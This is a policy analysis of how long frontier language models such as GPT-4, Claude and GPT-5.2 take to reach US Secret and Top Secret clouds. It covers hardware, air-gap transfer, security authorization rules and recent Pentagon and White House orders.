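The US government has also started planning facilities of its own. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which covers AI in national security. Section 4 gave White House officials 90 days to write a government-wide roadmap for access to advanced computing, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The roadmap must cover commissioning high-security AI computing facilities and setting up a test range for national security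 uses of AI.

The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026. It is unconfirmed whether officials finished the roadmap on time, and the government might reasonably keep a plan for high-security sites classified. If the roadmap becomes public, the most useful details would be the size of each facility, the date it opens and whether agencies may train models there or only run them. The word "commissioning" leaves open who would own the sites. The government could build them itself or pay AWS, CoreWeave or another company to do it. If it pays a company, some of the projects already announced might count toward the roadmap.

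## How late language models arrive in Secret and Top Secret clouds

The first large language model known to have run in a Top Secret cloud took 22 months to go from public release to approved use. A model released in December 2025 took about five weeks. The process did get faster, but most of the 22 months went to waiting for the platform that serves the models, which was already in place by December 2025.

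### GPT-4 and the wait for approval

Microsoft switched on GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models, in its Top Secret cloud on May 2, 2024. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that the company had spent 18 months on the project and overhauled an AI supercomputer in Iowa for it. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive whose team did the work, said no major language model had run fully cut off from the internet before. The team wasn't sure how to do it when they started in 2022.

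Microsoft's 18 months of work ended in May 2024, so it began around November 2022, about four months before GPT-4's public release, which is usually dated to March 14, 2023. Microsoft still finished more than 13 months after that release. Much of the effort probably went into computers and supporting software that any large model would have needed.

At that point, GPT-4 was installed but not authorized. About 10,000 people could in theory reach it, but the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it. Chappell wouldn't predict a date because "the government has a say," according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024).

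Approval took another eight and a half months. On January 16, 2025, Microsoft announced that 26 more of its products had met the intelligence community's security standard for Top Secret work, according to DefenseScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use*. One was Azure OpenAI, the platform through which Microsoft's customers use OpenAI's models. DISA approved the same platform for Secret data in early February, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025). Microsoft announced the Secret approval more than two months later, on April 16, in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025).

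By January 2025 the platform also offered GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model whose release is usually dated to May 13, 2024, 11 days after GPT-4 went live in the Top Secret cloud. GPT-4o's eight-month lag therefore almost exactly overlaps the period when Azure OpenAI was being accredited, so it is very weak evidence of how long GPT-4o would have taken to reach a platform that already had approval.

Chappell described the installed GPT-4 as static, meaning it could read an agency's files but didn't learn from them or from the internet. He wanted to keep the model from learning secrets from one person's questions and revealing them to someone else. Agencies could still fine-tune the model by training a copy further on data they chose, but the base model would stay the same until Microsoft brought in a new one. Commercial models don't usually learn from each question either, but their providers can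 replace them overnight.

### Five arrivals

AWS opened Bedrock in its Top Secret cloud on January 13, 2025, three days before Microsoft announced its own approval. The first language model available there was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In November 2025, AWS opened Bedrock in Secret-East with Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, a government version of another Anthropic model.

Microsoft's lag is the shortest of the five. The company announced OpenAI's newest reasoning model for both of its classified clouds on January 15, 2026, in *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026).

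| Model | Classified cloud | Public release | Arrival | Lag | Serving platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Azure Top Secret | March 14, 2023 | Installed May 2, 2024; approval announced January 16, 2025 | 13 and a half months to installation, 22 to approval | New |
| GPT-4o | Azure Top Secret | May 13, 2024 | Approval announced January 16, 2025 | 8 months | New |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AWS Top Secret | October 22, 2024 | January 13, 2025 | 83 days | Opened the same day |
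| Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 | AWS Secret-East | September 29, 2025 (public version) | November 22, 2025 | 54 days | Opened the same day |
| GPT-5.2 | Azure Secret and Top Secret | December 11, 2025 | January 15, 2026 | 35 days | Approved about a year earlier |

The public release dates used here are the commonly reported ones, which the classified announcements don't include. For GPT-5.2, *Azure OpenAI GPT-5.4 Availability* (Tomlinson, 2026), a customer's complaint on a Microsoft forum, confirms only that the release was in December, which puts the lag between 15 and 45 days. An error of a few days would hardly matter for the other models, but it could change whether GPT-5.2 arrived within a month of its public release.

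On March 17, 2026, Tomlinson complained that Microsoft's commercial cloud still lacked meaningful support for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. He was one annoyed customer and may have exaggerated. But if he was even partly right, some commercial users were struggling to get GPT-5.2 two months after Microsoft had announced it for Top Secret work.

### Whether later models arrive faster

The table suggests that the first model can't arrive until a serving platform is in place, and that later ones arrive within weeks. This is plausible because a platform gives every model the same interface, security controls and hardware. When AWS opened Bedrock in the Top Secret cloud, it told customers they could keep up with new model versions with few code changes.

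But the two Claude models are weak evidence for it, since each arrived on the day its platform opened. The 83 days and the 54 days measure how recent a model AWS chose for opening day, not how quickly AWS can update a running platform. Secret-East users waited 26 months for Bedrock, and until it opened they couldn't call any Claude model through it.

Other models from the same launches had much longer lags. Secret-East also got Amazon's Nova Lite, about a year after Amazon introduced it, and Titan Text Embeddings v2, a model used for document search, ten months after the Top Secret cloud did. AWS had evidently worked out how to run Titan on an isolated network by January 2025, but Secret users still had to wait for Bedrock.

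That leaves GPT-5.2 as the only clean test among the five. Azure OpenAI had held its Top Secret approval for a year and its Secret approval for about 11 months, and the model arrived in roughly five weeks. This fits the pattern well, but Microsoft may have made a special effort, since it said that government customers had asked for faster access and that their input led to "an accelerated release timeline."

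If a five-week lag had become normal, more announcements should have followed. Microsoft's *Azure Government* blog carried no announcement of a newer OpenAI model for the classified clouds between January 15 and September 9, 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, according to Tomlinson, and Microsoft made GPT-5.6 generally available to commercial customers on July 9 (Microsoft, 2026). If GPT-5.4 had not reached Microsoft's classified clouds by September 9, its lag had passed six months. However, Microsoft quite possibly stopped announcing each model, and a Pentagon official said in September that some military users had newer versions of ChatGPT.

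AWS's unclassified GovCloud provides a little more evidence. AWS (2026) added GPT-5.4 to Bedrock there on June 3, 90 days after OpenAI released it. Two of the three GPT-5.6 models followed on August 24 (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026), 46 days after they went on sale in Microsoft's commercial cloud. The wait roughly halved, as one would expect if AWS had solved some problems the first time. But two releases are weak evidence of a trend, and part of the first wait may have been for OpenAI's models to reach Bedrock at all.

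Short lags also matter more than they used to, because developers release models more often. GPT-5.2 reached the classified clouds with a lag of only 35 days, when it was still OpenAI's newest reasoning model. Classified users then had OpenAI's latest model for at most 49 days before GPT-5.4 came out.

### Government versions of public models

When AWS announced Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, it didn't explain how the model differs from the public Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 54-day lag is therefore between two related but not identical products. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't carry the "Claude Gov" label in the Top Secret cloud, so its 83-day lag is closer to a like-for-like comparison.

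Government variants are also common outside the classified regions. GenAI.mil uses modified versions of the public Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, according to Breaking Defense (2026). A developer can change the model itself, for example by training it to refuse fewer military requests, or change only the product around it, such as how it stores conversations or which features it offers.

In what it has published about ChatGPT Mil, its version of ChatGPT, the Pentagon describes the product but doesn't specify whether the underlying model differs from the public one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that data stays inside the military's environment and that OpenAI doesn't train its models on it. At launch, the main features were chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (saved setups for repeated tasks), and the Pentagon promised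 others "over time."

A government variant takes longer to arrive if the developer has to retrain and retest the model, but it may arrive quickly because the developer has left something out. Users can't assume that Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 would match the public Claude Sonnet 4.5's test scores.

Missing features can matter as much as the age of the model. One US official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil didn't let other software call its models, couldn't work inside an email inbox and didn't let the official build agents. In May the War Department had said that personnel had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, so the official presumably meant more capable ones. The time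 comparison is one person's estimate about an unclassified system, but a newer model without these features wouldn't resolve most of the official's complaints.

### The 30-day rule

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors for "the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release." The order appears under the heading "AI Model Parity" in an AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old."

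This is the closest public equivalent to the parity clause that the Pentagon's cloud contract may contain. Hegseth also made speed of delivery a primary criterion for buying models, so a developer that can't deliver within 30 days could lose business to one that can.

The 30-day rule is looser than it sounds, because the office must set up a schedule that "enables" deployment within 30 days but doesn't have to ensure that every model arrives by then. The paragraph also doesn't specify which networks the rule covers. Elsewhere in the memo, Hegseth said GenAI.mil should bring leading models to three million people "at all classification levels," so he probably had the classified networks in mind. But the office could still deploy a model on an unclassified network within 30 days and report success. "Deployed" could also mean installed, authorized or open to users, and more than eight months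 passed between GPT-4's installation and its authorization.

To ease approvals, the memo also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute. It told the AI office to push for reciprocity, under which one part of the department accepts a security approval that another has already granted. These arrangements might have shortened GPT-4's wait if they had existed earlier, but the intelligence community controlled that accreditation, and Hegseth's order doesn't bind agencies outside his department.

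GPT-5.2 reached Microsoft's classified clouds six days after Hegseth signed the memo. The rule is very unlikely to be the reason, because Microsoft must have begun the work earlier. Counting from the usually cited release date, the model would also have missed the limit by five days.

### NSPM-11

NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, extended the effort beyond the Pentagon. Section 4(a) gave the secretary of war, the director of national intelligence and the heads of agencies with intelligence units 120 days, until October 3, to update their procurement processes. The White House described the aim as "closing the capability gap" between the public and the national security workforce. It is unconfirmed whether the agencies met the deadline.

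Section 4(a) sets no time limit comparable to the 30 days. It calls for "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models from several vendors, and an earlier section says national security staff should get them "without delay." An agency could rewrite its purchasing rules by the deadline and still get its models six months late. But the memorandum does cover the intelligence agencies, whose approval GPT-4 had to wait for.

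Section 4(f) of NSPM-11 also orders the agencies to start joint exchanges for data and models, accessible from several separate networks. If the exchanges work as intended, an agency could get a model that another agency had already brought across the air gap.

The other part may add delay. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval." Developers therefore need government approval to replace an agency's model with a newer one, which they don't need for models they offer the public, and the lag will depend partly on how long approval takes.

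### What followed the orders

On May 1, almost four months after Hegseth's memo, the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its Secret and more highly classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. SpaceX is included because its AI business develops Grok. Anthropic, whose models were already in use on classified systems, is absent because of a dispute with the Pentagon.

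The agreements created a legal route onto the networks, and the companies promised resources to deploy their products at both levels. The department named no models or dates, so the lag can't be measured from these commitments. Around the same time, Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, said it was looking to modernize GenAI.mil "not just at IL5, but IL6 and IL7," according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

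GenAI.mil shows how long a new product can take to arrive even when no classified data is involved. The platform opened on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini for Government, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on February 9, 2026, that ChatGPT would join it. In mid-June, Kelley and Konkel's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026) reported a new target date of early July.

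ChatGPT went live on August 31, together with Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). That was about eight weeks after the target and almost seven months after OpenAI's announcement. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that months of security testing came first. The release was for unclassified data, up to IL5.

Grok's arrival date is less certain. Breaking Defense wrote in February that the Pentagon had added it to the site on December 22. The department announced the launch on August 31, so the December event may have been an agreement or a statement of plans. If Breaking Defense was right, Grok had already been available for eight months by then.

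ChatGPT's delay doesn't clearly breach the 30-day rule, because ChatGPT Mil was a new product that needed its first approval, as Bedrock and Azure OpenAI did before it. It can also run successive OpenAI models, and the Pentagon didn't name the one it launched with. A better test of the rule will be how soon OpenAI's next model appears in it.

OpenAI's models on other unclassified government services give a rough idea of what to expect:

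| Model | Government service | Arrival | Days after commercial release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | AWS GovCloud-West | June 3, 2026 | 90 |
| GPT-5.6 | ChatGPT Enterprise | By August 4, 2026 | 26 at most |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | AWS GovCloud | August 24, 2026 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Azure Government | September 9, 2026 | 62 |

Only ChatGPT Enterprise got a model within 30 days. This business version of ChatGPT is approved under FedRAMP, the government's general security program for cloud services. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 had arrived there. A civilian agency could therefore use GPT-5.6 almost four weeks before any version of ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil.

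The last row comes from Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026). GPT-5.6 took 62 days to reach Microsoft's unclassified government cloud, while GPT-5.2 took about 35 days to reach its Secret and Top Secret clouds. Microsoft can evidently deliver a model to an isolated network faster than it delivers some models to a connected one. As with ordinary cloud services, the lag seems to depend partly on which customer is asking and how urgent the request is.

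### Replacing Claude on classified systems

About three months after Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 reached Secret-East, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms that barred using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose.

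On September 10, 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said that "about 90%" of the work had moved to other models. He expected to finish by the end of the month. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for intelligence and targeting, had switched "months ago." It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon finished on time.

Michael's figure is hard to interpret because he didn't say whether it referred to systems, users or contracts. But even on a generous reading, the Pentagon needed more than six months to move most of its classified work from one developer's models to others, despite strong reasons to hurry. Switching developers takes more work than changing model versions, which AWS had promised would need little new code. Other companies had also built Claude into systems they sold to the military, and each of those systems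 would have needed some retesting.

After a new model arrives in a classified region, people who use it through other software have to wait longer, until somebody connects it to their tools and checks that the results are still good.

The episode also exposed the risk of depending on one developer, which lag figures don't measure. Michael said the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model," and called this a mistake regardless of the dispute. If the only developer on a classified network falls behind its competitors, users there fall behind too, even if they get every new version on the day of release. If that developer leaves, as Anthropic did, users may have to return to whatever else is approved. Agreements with several companies reduce the risk, though each new supplier adds another set of models to approve.

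The replacement did bring newer models onto classified systems. Michael said that Maven's users had seen "the newer versions" of ChatGPT and liked them much better than Anthropic's models, and that they found Grok far faster than both. He was defending his own department's decision, so his account of their preferences deserves some caution, but he was in a good position to know whether Maven had those models. He gave no version numbers or dates, so the lag could be anything from days to many months.

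### Specialists before the general workforce

Maven's users had ChatGPT and Grok on classified systems by early September. For most of the department, such access was still only planned on September 22, according to Harper. The difference comes from how the Pentagon buys and approves software.

A specialist program such as Maven has its own contractor, budget and security approval. If its managers want a new model, Palantir can connect it to one application, and officials can judge the risk for a known group of users doing a specific kind of work. GenAI.mil has to suit a workforce of three million people, who might ask about anything from travel forms to contract law. A classified version would have to keep users from seeing information they aren't cleared for. It would also need enough computing power for all of them, and computing power is already scarce.

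Some groups of specialists are large. The Pentagon counted more than 100,000 Maven users in September. That is about 6% of the 1.7 million people who had used GenAI.mil, but ten times the number who could in theory reach GPT-4 in the Top Secret cloud in 2024.

The Army has its own chatbot, CamoGPT, which can process Secret data on SIPRNet. According to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, it was already in use in January 2026, when GenAI.mil was a month old and limited to unclassified data. Soldiers with access to CamoGPT could use a language model on Secret documents long before GenAI.mil let them do so. But CamoGPT didn't necessarily run a frontier model, and we can't calculate the lag without knowing which model it ran and from what date.

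Separate programs also have drawbacks. A tool that one part of the military approves may be unavailable in another, and users who get a model through a special program before it is widely available can also lose access to it early. NIPRGPT, an earlier Pentagon chatbot for unclassified work, had about 700,000 users, but the Army blocked it over worries about cybersecurity and data governance, and the Pentagon shut it down at the end of 2025. One defense official thought it was more capable than the early GenAI.mil.

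Some users get models before the public does, as the National Security Agency did with Anthropic's Mythos. A 30-day rule that starts at public release does not cover these cases.

A single model can therefore have different lags on different platforms at the same classification level. Maven's users had access to some version of ChatGPT by September 10, but users with the same clearance who relied on GenAI.mil still lacked it on September 22. It is unconfirmed whether the wider rollout has begun since.

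## What causes the delay

In December 2025 and January 2026, six weeks apart, Microsoft made two products available in its isolated Secret and Top Secret clouds. They were a server with Nvidia's H200 GPUs, which commercial customers had been renting for 428 days, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had been public for 35 days. The provider and the clouds were the same, but the server took 12 times as long to arrive.

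Isolation alone doesn't seem to explain the delay, since it should have held up the server and the model for about equally long. Most of the server's delay probably came from steps that the model could skip or finish faster. US rules and the technology determine those steps, but how Microsoft's 14 months divide among them is unconfirmed.

### Hardware and buildings

A provider first has to decide whether demand justifies the work. Adding GPU servers is an expensive risk because Microsoft can't rent the chips it puts in a classified region to commercial customers, and equipment that has held classified data can't simply go back to an ordinary data center if nobody uses it. Adding a model is a much easier decision because copying it costs little, and Microsoft can use the chips for another model if users ignore it.

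Next, the provider has to obtain the servers and check that nobody has tampered with them. The intelligence agencies' main rulebook for approving computer systems is Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The current version, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management* (October 2024), treats supply chain risk as an integral part of security risk. It is unconfirmed how long it takes to inspect a shipment of GPU servers.

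The buildings that house the servers also need security authorization, so a provider that runs out of space can't lease just any empty data hall. Microsoft holds an ICD 503 authorization for its Top Secret cloud, and the facilities have a separate one under ICD 705, the directive on physical security for places that handle the most sensitive intelligence.

Power requirements add to the delay. A server with eight H200s can draw roughly 10 kilowatts, as much as many older data centers allow for an entire rack of equipment. If an accredited data hall can't supply and cool that load, the provider has to rebuild it or find another, while still meeting the security rules.

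AWS says its partner Westway can get approved companies classified facilities and a connection to the Top Secret cloud "in weeks rather than years," which suggests that a company starting with no accredited space should expect to wait years. However, this claim is advertising, and it concerns contractors who need access to the cloud, not halls full of GPUs.

The Pentagon wants more secure data centers, and in its January AI strategy it promised to work with other agencies on technical standards for new ones. Hegseth also plans to put computing power on military bases, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

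Microsoft could avoid nearly all of this delay with GPT-5.2. Azure OpenAI was already running models in both clouds, so Microsoft already had accelerators in approved buildings there. The H200 servers that became available six weeks earlier may also have helped.

### Adapting software and moving it across the boundary

Commercial cloud software relies on outside connections in many small ways. A program may download a component when it starts, check a license with the seller, or get a password from another cloud service. These requests fail on an isolated network, so engineers have to supply a local substitute or remove the need for one. If the program depends on a cloud service that the region lacks, they must add that service first or leave out the feature that uses it.

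This was presumably a large part of Microsoft's 18-month project to install GPT-4. By the time GPT-5.2 came out, Microsoft had a working platform, and a new model could reuse most of it. A new server type needs its own drivers, management tools and network software, which all have to work with the software versions already in the region.

Engineers can do much of this work outside the region, on a development copy that contains no classified data. But the copy needs a separate authorization, and the rules are unclear about how strict it has to be, according to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study of military software approvals written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Most programs choose the stricter standard because changing levels halfway through is so disruptive.

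Staff must then move the finished code and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) into the region, either on physical media or through a cross-domain solution, a guarded link that controls what passes between networks of different classification. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency sets the requirements for these links through an interagency committee and tests the products before agencies can treat them as approved.

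Copying is quick. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, for a total of 8 trillion bits. Over a link that carries a billion bits a second, the transfer would take

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds,

or a little over two hours. A link a tenth as fast would need less than a day. If crossing the boundary takes weeks, the time must go into checks, approvals and waiting for staff. The checks are also harder for weights than for ordinary software, because a scanner can search a program for known malware, but nobody can read a trillion numbers and be sure that the model has no hidden behavior. How long these checks take in practice is unconfirmed.

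Deploying a new system also means going through the region's security checks more than once. When a new server crashes inside the region, its designers can't log in remotely to see why. Someone with a clearance has to diagnose the fault there or get permission to send the error report out, and the fix then has to come in through the same checks. A new kind of hardware probably needs more rounds of diagnosis and repair than a new model on a familiar platform.

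### Who gives approval

The system then needs an authorization to operate. US agencies follow a common process for this, the Risk Management Framework. *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025) describes it for the Air Force. After some preparation, the system's owner rates how much harm a breach would do, chooses security controls to match and puts them in place. An assessor tests the controls, and a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The owner then monitors the system for as long as it runs. The catalog of possible controls has more than 1,000 entries, and according to Carroll, several hundred apply to a typical military or intelligence system.

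Under ICD 503, the senior official who decides whether to approve a system must be a government employee and is normally the agency's chief information officer. The assessor works for that official but can't make the decision. The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse, and must give reasons. Each network needs its own decision, so approval for Top Secret use doesn't cover the Secret version of the same product. The directive sets no deadline for any of these steps.

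Services that the whole intelligence community shares can have a single authorizing official, usually the community's chief information officer. Carroll thinks the intelligence agencies can be faster than the military because they have flatter organizations and a single process. This might be one reason Bedrock reached the Top Secret cloud before the Secret one. Still, the same community took eight and a half months to approve GPT-4.

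DISA runs the Pentagon's separate authorization process, using the cloud security guide that defines Impact Level 6. AWS designed its Secret cloud to meet both this guide and ICD 503 because it serves defense and intelligence customers.

Even after a cloud service receives a provisional authorization, a military program that uses it for a new mission needs its own authorization, because an authorization covers people and procedures as well as technology. Carroll says program managers and contractors often mistakenly believe that the provisional authorization is enough. The first classified use of a new server or model can therefore come well after the provider's announcement.

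Some kinds of data need another approval. On June 30, 2026, NNSA, the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, announced that it had set up a cloud environment with AWS for Secret data about nuclear weapons, which US law classifies as Restricted Data (NNSA, 2026). It was the first cloud environment with an enterprise-wide authorization for such data. By then, AWS's Secret Region had been open for more than eight and a half years.

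### How long approval takes

There is no reliable average for how long an authorization takes. Carroll searched public and internal government records for a benchmark for the whole process or any single stage and found none. People also measure from different starting points. A program manager may count from the signing of the contract, while the authorizing official counts from the day a complete set of documents arrives.

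The partial evidence suggests that a first approval often takes a year or more:

| Evidence | Duration | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 200 Pentagon decision makers | 12 to 18 months or longer, none under six | The sponsor sells a faster route |
| One security firm's 20 projects | Up to 36 months | Internal survey, several agencies |
| One program's search for an official | Backlog of more than a year | A single case |
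| GPT-4 in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud | Eight and a half months after installation | Excludes earlier preparation |

The survey comes from an article in Defense One (2026) sponsored by Second Front, whose platform helps software companies get approval. Second Front therefore benefits if the normal process looks slow. The second and third rows come from Carroll.

Much of the time passes before anyone examines the technology. A company new to government work first has to find an official with the right authority and some free time, and no public directory lists them. It then has to find out what that official wants. Some officials keep their forms on internal sites that outsiders can't open, and more than half of the security firm's 20 projects lost time getting credentials or access to such sites.

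Even after a company submits its documents, it may wait months for a decision. An official can be responsible for hundreds of systems and have only a handful of staff. Officials could also take the blame for a breach, while nobody holds them accountable for the consequences of a delay. Assessors may also not understand the systems they assess. Carroll reports that they routinely ask cloud companies for hardware documents that make no sense for a cloud service.

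Microsoft and AWS know the officials and the forms, so they should avoid the worst of this. Using an approved platform saves even more time. Carroll estimates that such a platform can automatically satisfy more than 80% of the controls required for a program designed to run on it. She is describing platforms for government software, but a model on Azure OpenAI should benefit in much the same way. GPT-5.2's 35 days would have been very short for a full authorization, so officials probably treated the model as a change to a system they had already approved.

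Updates that make significant changes may also have to go back to the official, but the rules don't define "significant" precisely. One provider could install an update at once while a more cautious one holds it back for months.

### Why agencies repeat each other's work

Reciprocity is supposed to prevent duplicate reviews by letting one agency rely on another's security assessment or approval. The intelligence agencies adopted it in the first version of ICD 503 in 2008. Under the current version, they are to accept each other's assessments "to the maximum extent practical," and to make similar use of the Pentagon's assessments if these follow compatible standards.

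A large exception is that an official who thinks more testing is necessary can order it. Agencies should also test any differences in how they have set up the system. If one agency objects to another's decision, the community's chief information officer mediates, again with no deadline.

The directive also gives officials a reason to be careful. Intelligence systems are so interconnected that a risk accepted by one agency is effectively accepted by all. This is a good argument for common standards, but it also means that an official who relies on another agency's careless review could expose them all.

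Carroll finds three reasons why reciprocity fails in the military: officials want different controls and documents even for similar systems, they often can't find or open each other's files, and they gain little by relying on someone else's judgment. A system's owner may therefore find it easier to start again and upload the old evidence by hand.

The Pentagon has tried to fix this with its *Cybersecurity Reciprocity Playbook* (2024), which covers sharing work with the intelligence agencies. Yet in Second Front's survey, 44% of respondents considered automatic reciprocity largely "aspirational" and another 9% called it impossible. According to Porchia and Finkenstadt, the Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the Pentagon had only partly carried out a recommendation to set up a reciprocity process.

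Congress has since gone further in its defense act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Pentagon to set time limits for authorizations, justify delays in writing and give applicants a way to appeal. But the act doesn't cover the intelligence agencies' officials, so a product that needs approval from both could get the Pentagon's on time and still wait for the other. NSPM-12 might help, because it puts the Pentagon's and the intelligence community's chief information officers on one committee that can issue binding security standards. But it doesn't oblige either of them to accept the other's approvals.

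### Which steps can overlap

A provider doesn't have to do all of this in order. It can prepare the building while it waits for the chips, and its engineers can adapt the software and draft the security documents at the same time. But nobody can test a server in the region until the hardware is installed and the software has crossed the boundary, and the official needs the test results before deciding.

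| Step | Has to wait for | H200 server | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to proceed | Nothing | Commits costly chips | Cheap and reversible |
| Obtain and inspect hardware | The decision | Required | Probably already there |
| Prepare an accredited building | The decision | May need new power and cooling | Already done |
| Adapt the software | Access to the item outside | New drivers and network software | Changes to a working platform |
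| Move it across the boundary | Adapted software | Repeated for each fix | Mostly weights and some code |
| Test inside the region | Hardware and software in place | Whole machine and network | Model on known hardware |
| Authorize | Test results | New equipment to review | Probably a change to an approved service |

The total therefore depends on the slowest of the parallel steps:

time = longest of (hardware and building, software, documents) + testing + authorization

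Suppose that hardware and building work takes eight months, while software takes four and documents take three in parallel. Testing then takes one month and authorization three, for a total of 8 + 1 + 3 = 12 months. Halving the software time would save nothing, because the servers would still take eight months. Halving the authorization time would save a month and a half, and halving the hardware and building time would save four months. These numbers are invented, but the same logic applies to any provider whose chips arrive after its software is ready.

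The provider can also start work on the classified version before the commercial release, in which case the lag understates how long the work takes. Microsoft receives each OpenAI model before selling it, so it could have begun preparing GPT-5.2 for the classified clouds before December 2025.

### Comparing the causes

The two Microsoft products differ in too many ways to show which of these steps mattered most. Other pairs of arrivals narrow it down, because each holds some of the possible causes roughly constant:

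| Comparison | Roughly the same | Lags | Most likely cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| G6 and M6id servers, AWS Secret | Provider, region, isolation | 11 and 37 months | Demand |
| Bedrock, AWS Top Secret and Secret | Provider, software, isolation | 15 to 16 and 26 months | Demand or separate approvals |
| Google's isolated cloud, Secret data | Product, classification level | 13 months (intelligence) and 26 (Pentagon) | Separate approvals |
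| P5 in AWS Secret and P6-B200 in GovCloud | Provider, type of machine | 13 and 12 months | Little difference to explain |

The effect of **paperwork** is clearest in Google's case, where the Pentagon's approval came 13 months after the intelligence community's. Google might have applied to the Pentagon later, in which case paperwork would explain only part of that gap. For GPT-4, waiting for approval took eight and a half months of the 22-month delay, or almost 40%.

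An AWS employee told Carroll that lengthy authorizations can keep the company from offering more secure designs in its isolated partitions. AWS would benefit from lighter rules, but it also does the work and should know what slows it down. Paperwork can't directly explain why 69 AWS services with IL5 approval aren't in DISA's queue for IL6, though the prospect of a long review may have deterred AWS from seeking approval.

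Low demand is the best explanation for the M6id's delay. AWS released this general-purpose server almost two years before the G6, a GPU server, but brought it to the Secret Region four months after the G6. The G6 was more specialized and no easier to install. Customers in the region could do without the M6id because they already had other general-purpose machines. However, outsiders can't see demand. They infer it when no other explanation fits, and the same reasoning could be used to explain any delay.

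High demand doesn't guarantee a short wait either. Agencies badly wanted language models in 2024 and 2025, but Bedrock took 26 months after its release to reach Secret-East.

**Scarce chips** account for much of the delay to GPU servers, which also reach unclassified regions late. The G6 took six months to reach some commercial regions and the B200 took 12 months to reach GovCloud, so the P5's 13-month delay in the Secret Region seems fairly ordinary. But a GPU shortage can't explain why software such as Secrets Manager reached the Secret Region almost four years after it reached GovCloud.

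Missing software mostly delays the first product of its kind, as it did with GPT-4. It can't fully explain why users at the Secret level waited ten months for Bedrock after AWS had it working on the isolated Top Secret network.

Isolation makes all of these causes worse, because a provider has to duplicate the hardware, replace outside connections and bring every fix through a security checkpoint. But when those things are already in place and customers urgently want a model, as with GPT-5.2, the provider can bring it across an air gap in weeks.

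### The argument over removing checks

Officials want to speed up approval, the part of the delay they control. In his January memo, which also set the 30-day target for new models, Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment." Air University reported that he later called slow authorizations "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences." His Barrier Removal Board can already waive non-statutory requirements.

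Slow approval also weakens security, because a system that waits months for a patch stays vulnerable in the meantime. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that faulty software had led to civilian deaths while fixes for known problems awaited authorization. This is one person's account, but it shows that leaving a system unchanged has risks too.

Faster approval would help some products far more than others. It could have brought GPT-4 to users months earlier, but it would have done little for the M6id, assuming low demand caused that delay. A waiver also can't supply GPUs or electricity for the building.

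Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the old barriers had to go, but they object that the Pentagon removed them without building up its ability to test what it was letting in. In May, it went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight, with no matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. They also argue that rushing tests to meet a 30-day target could backfire, because operators will avoid a model if nobody knows how it fails.

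The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions as of February 2026, according to a Government Accountability Office audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

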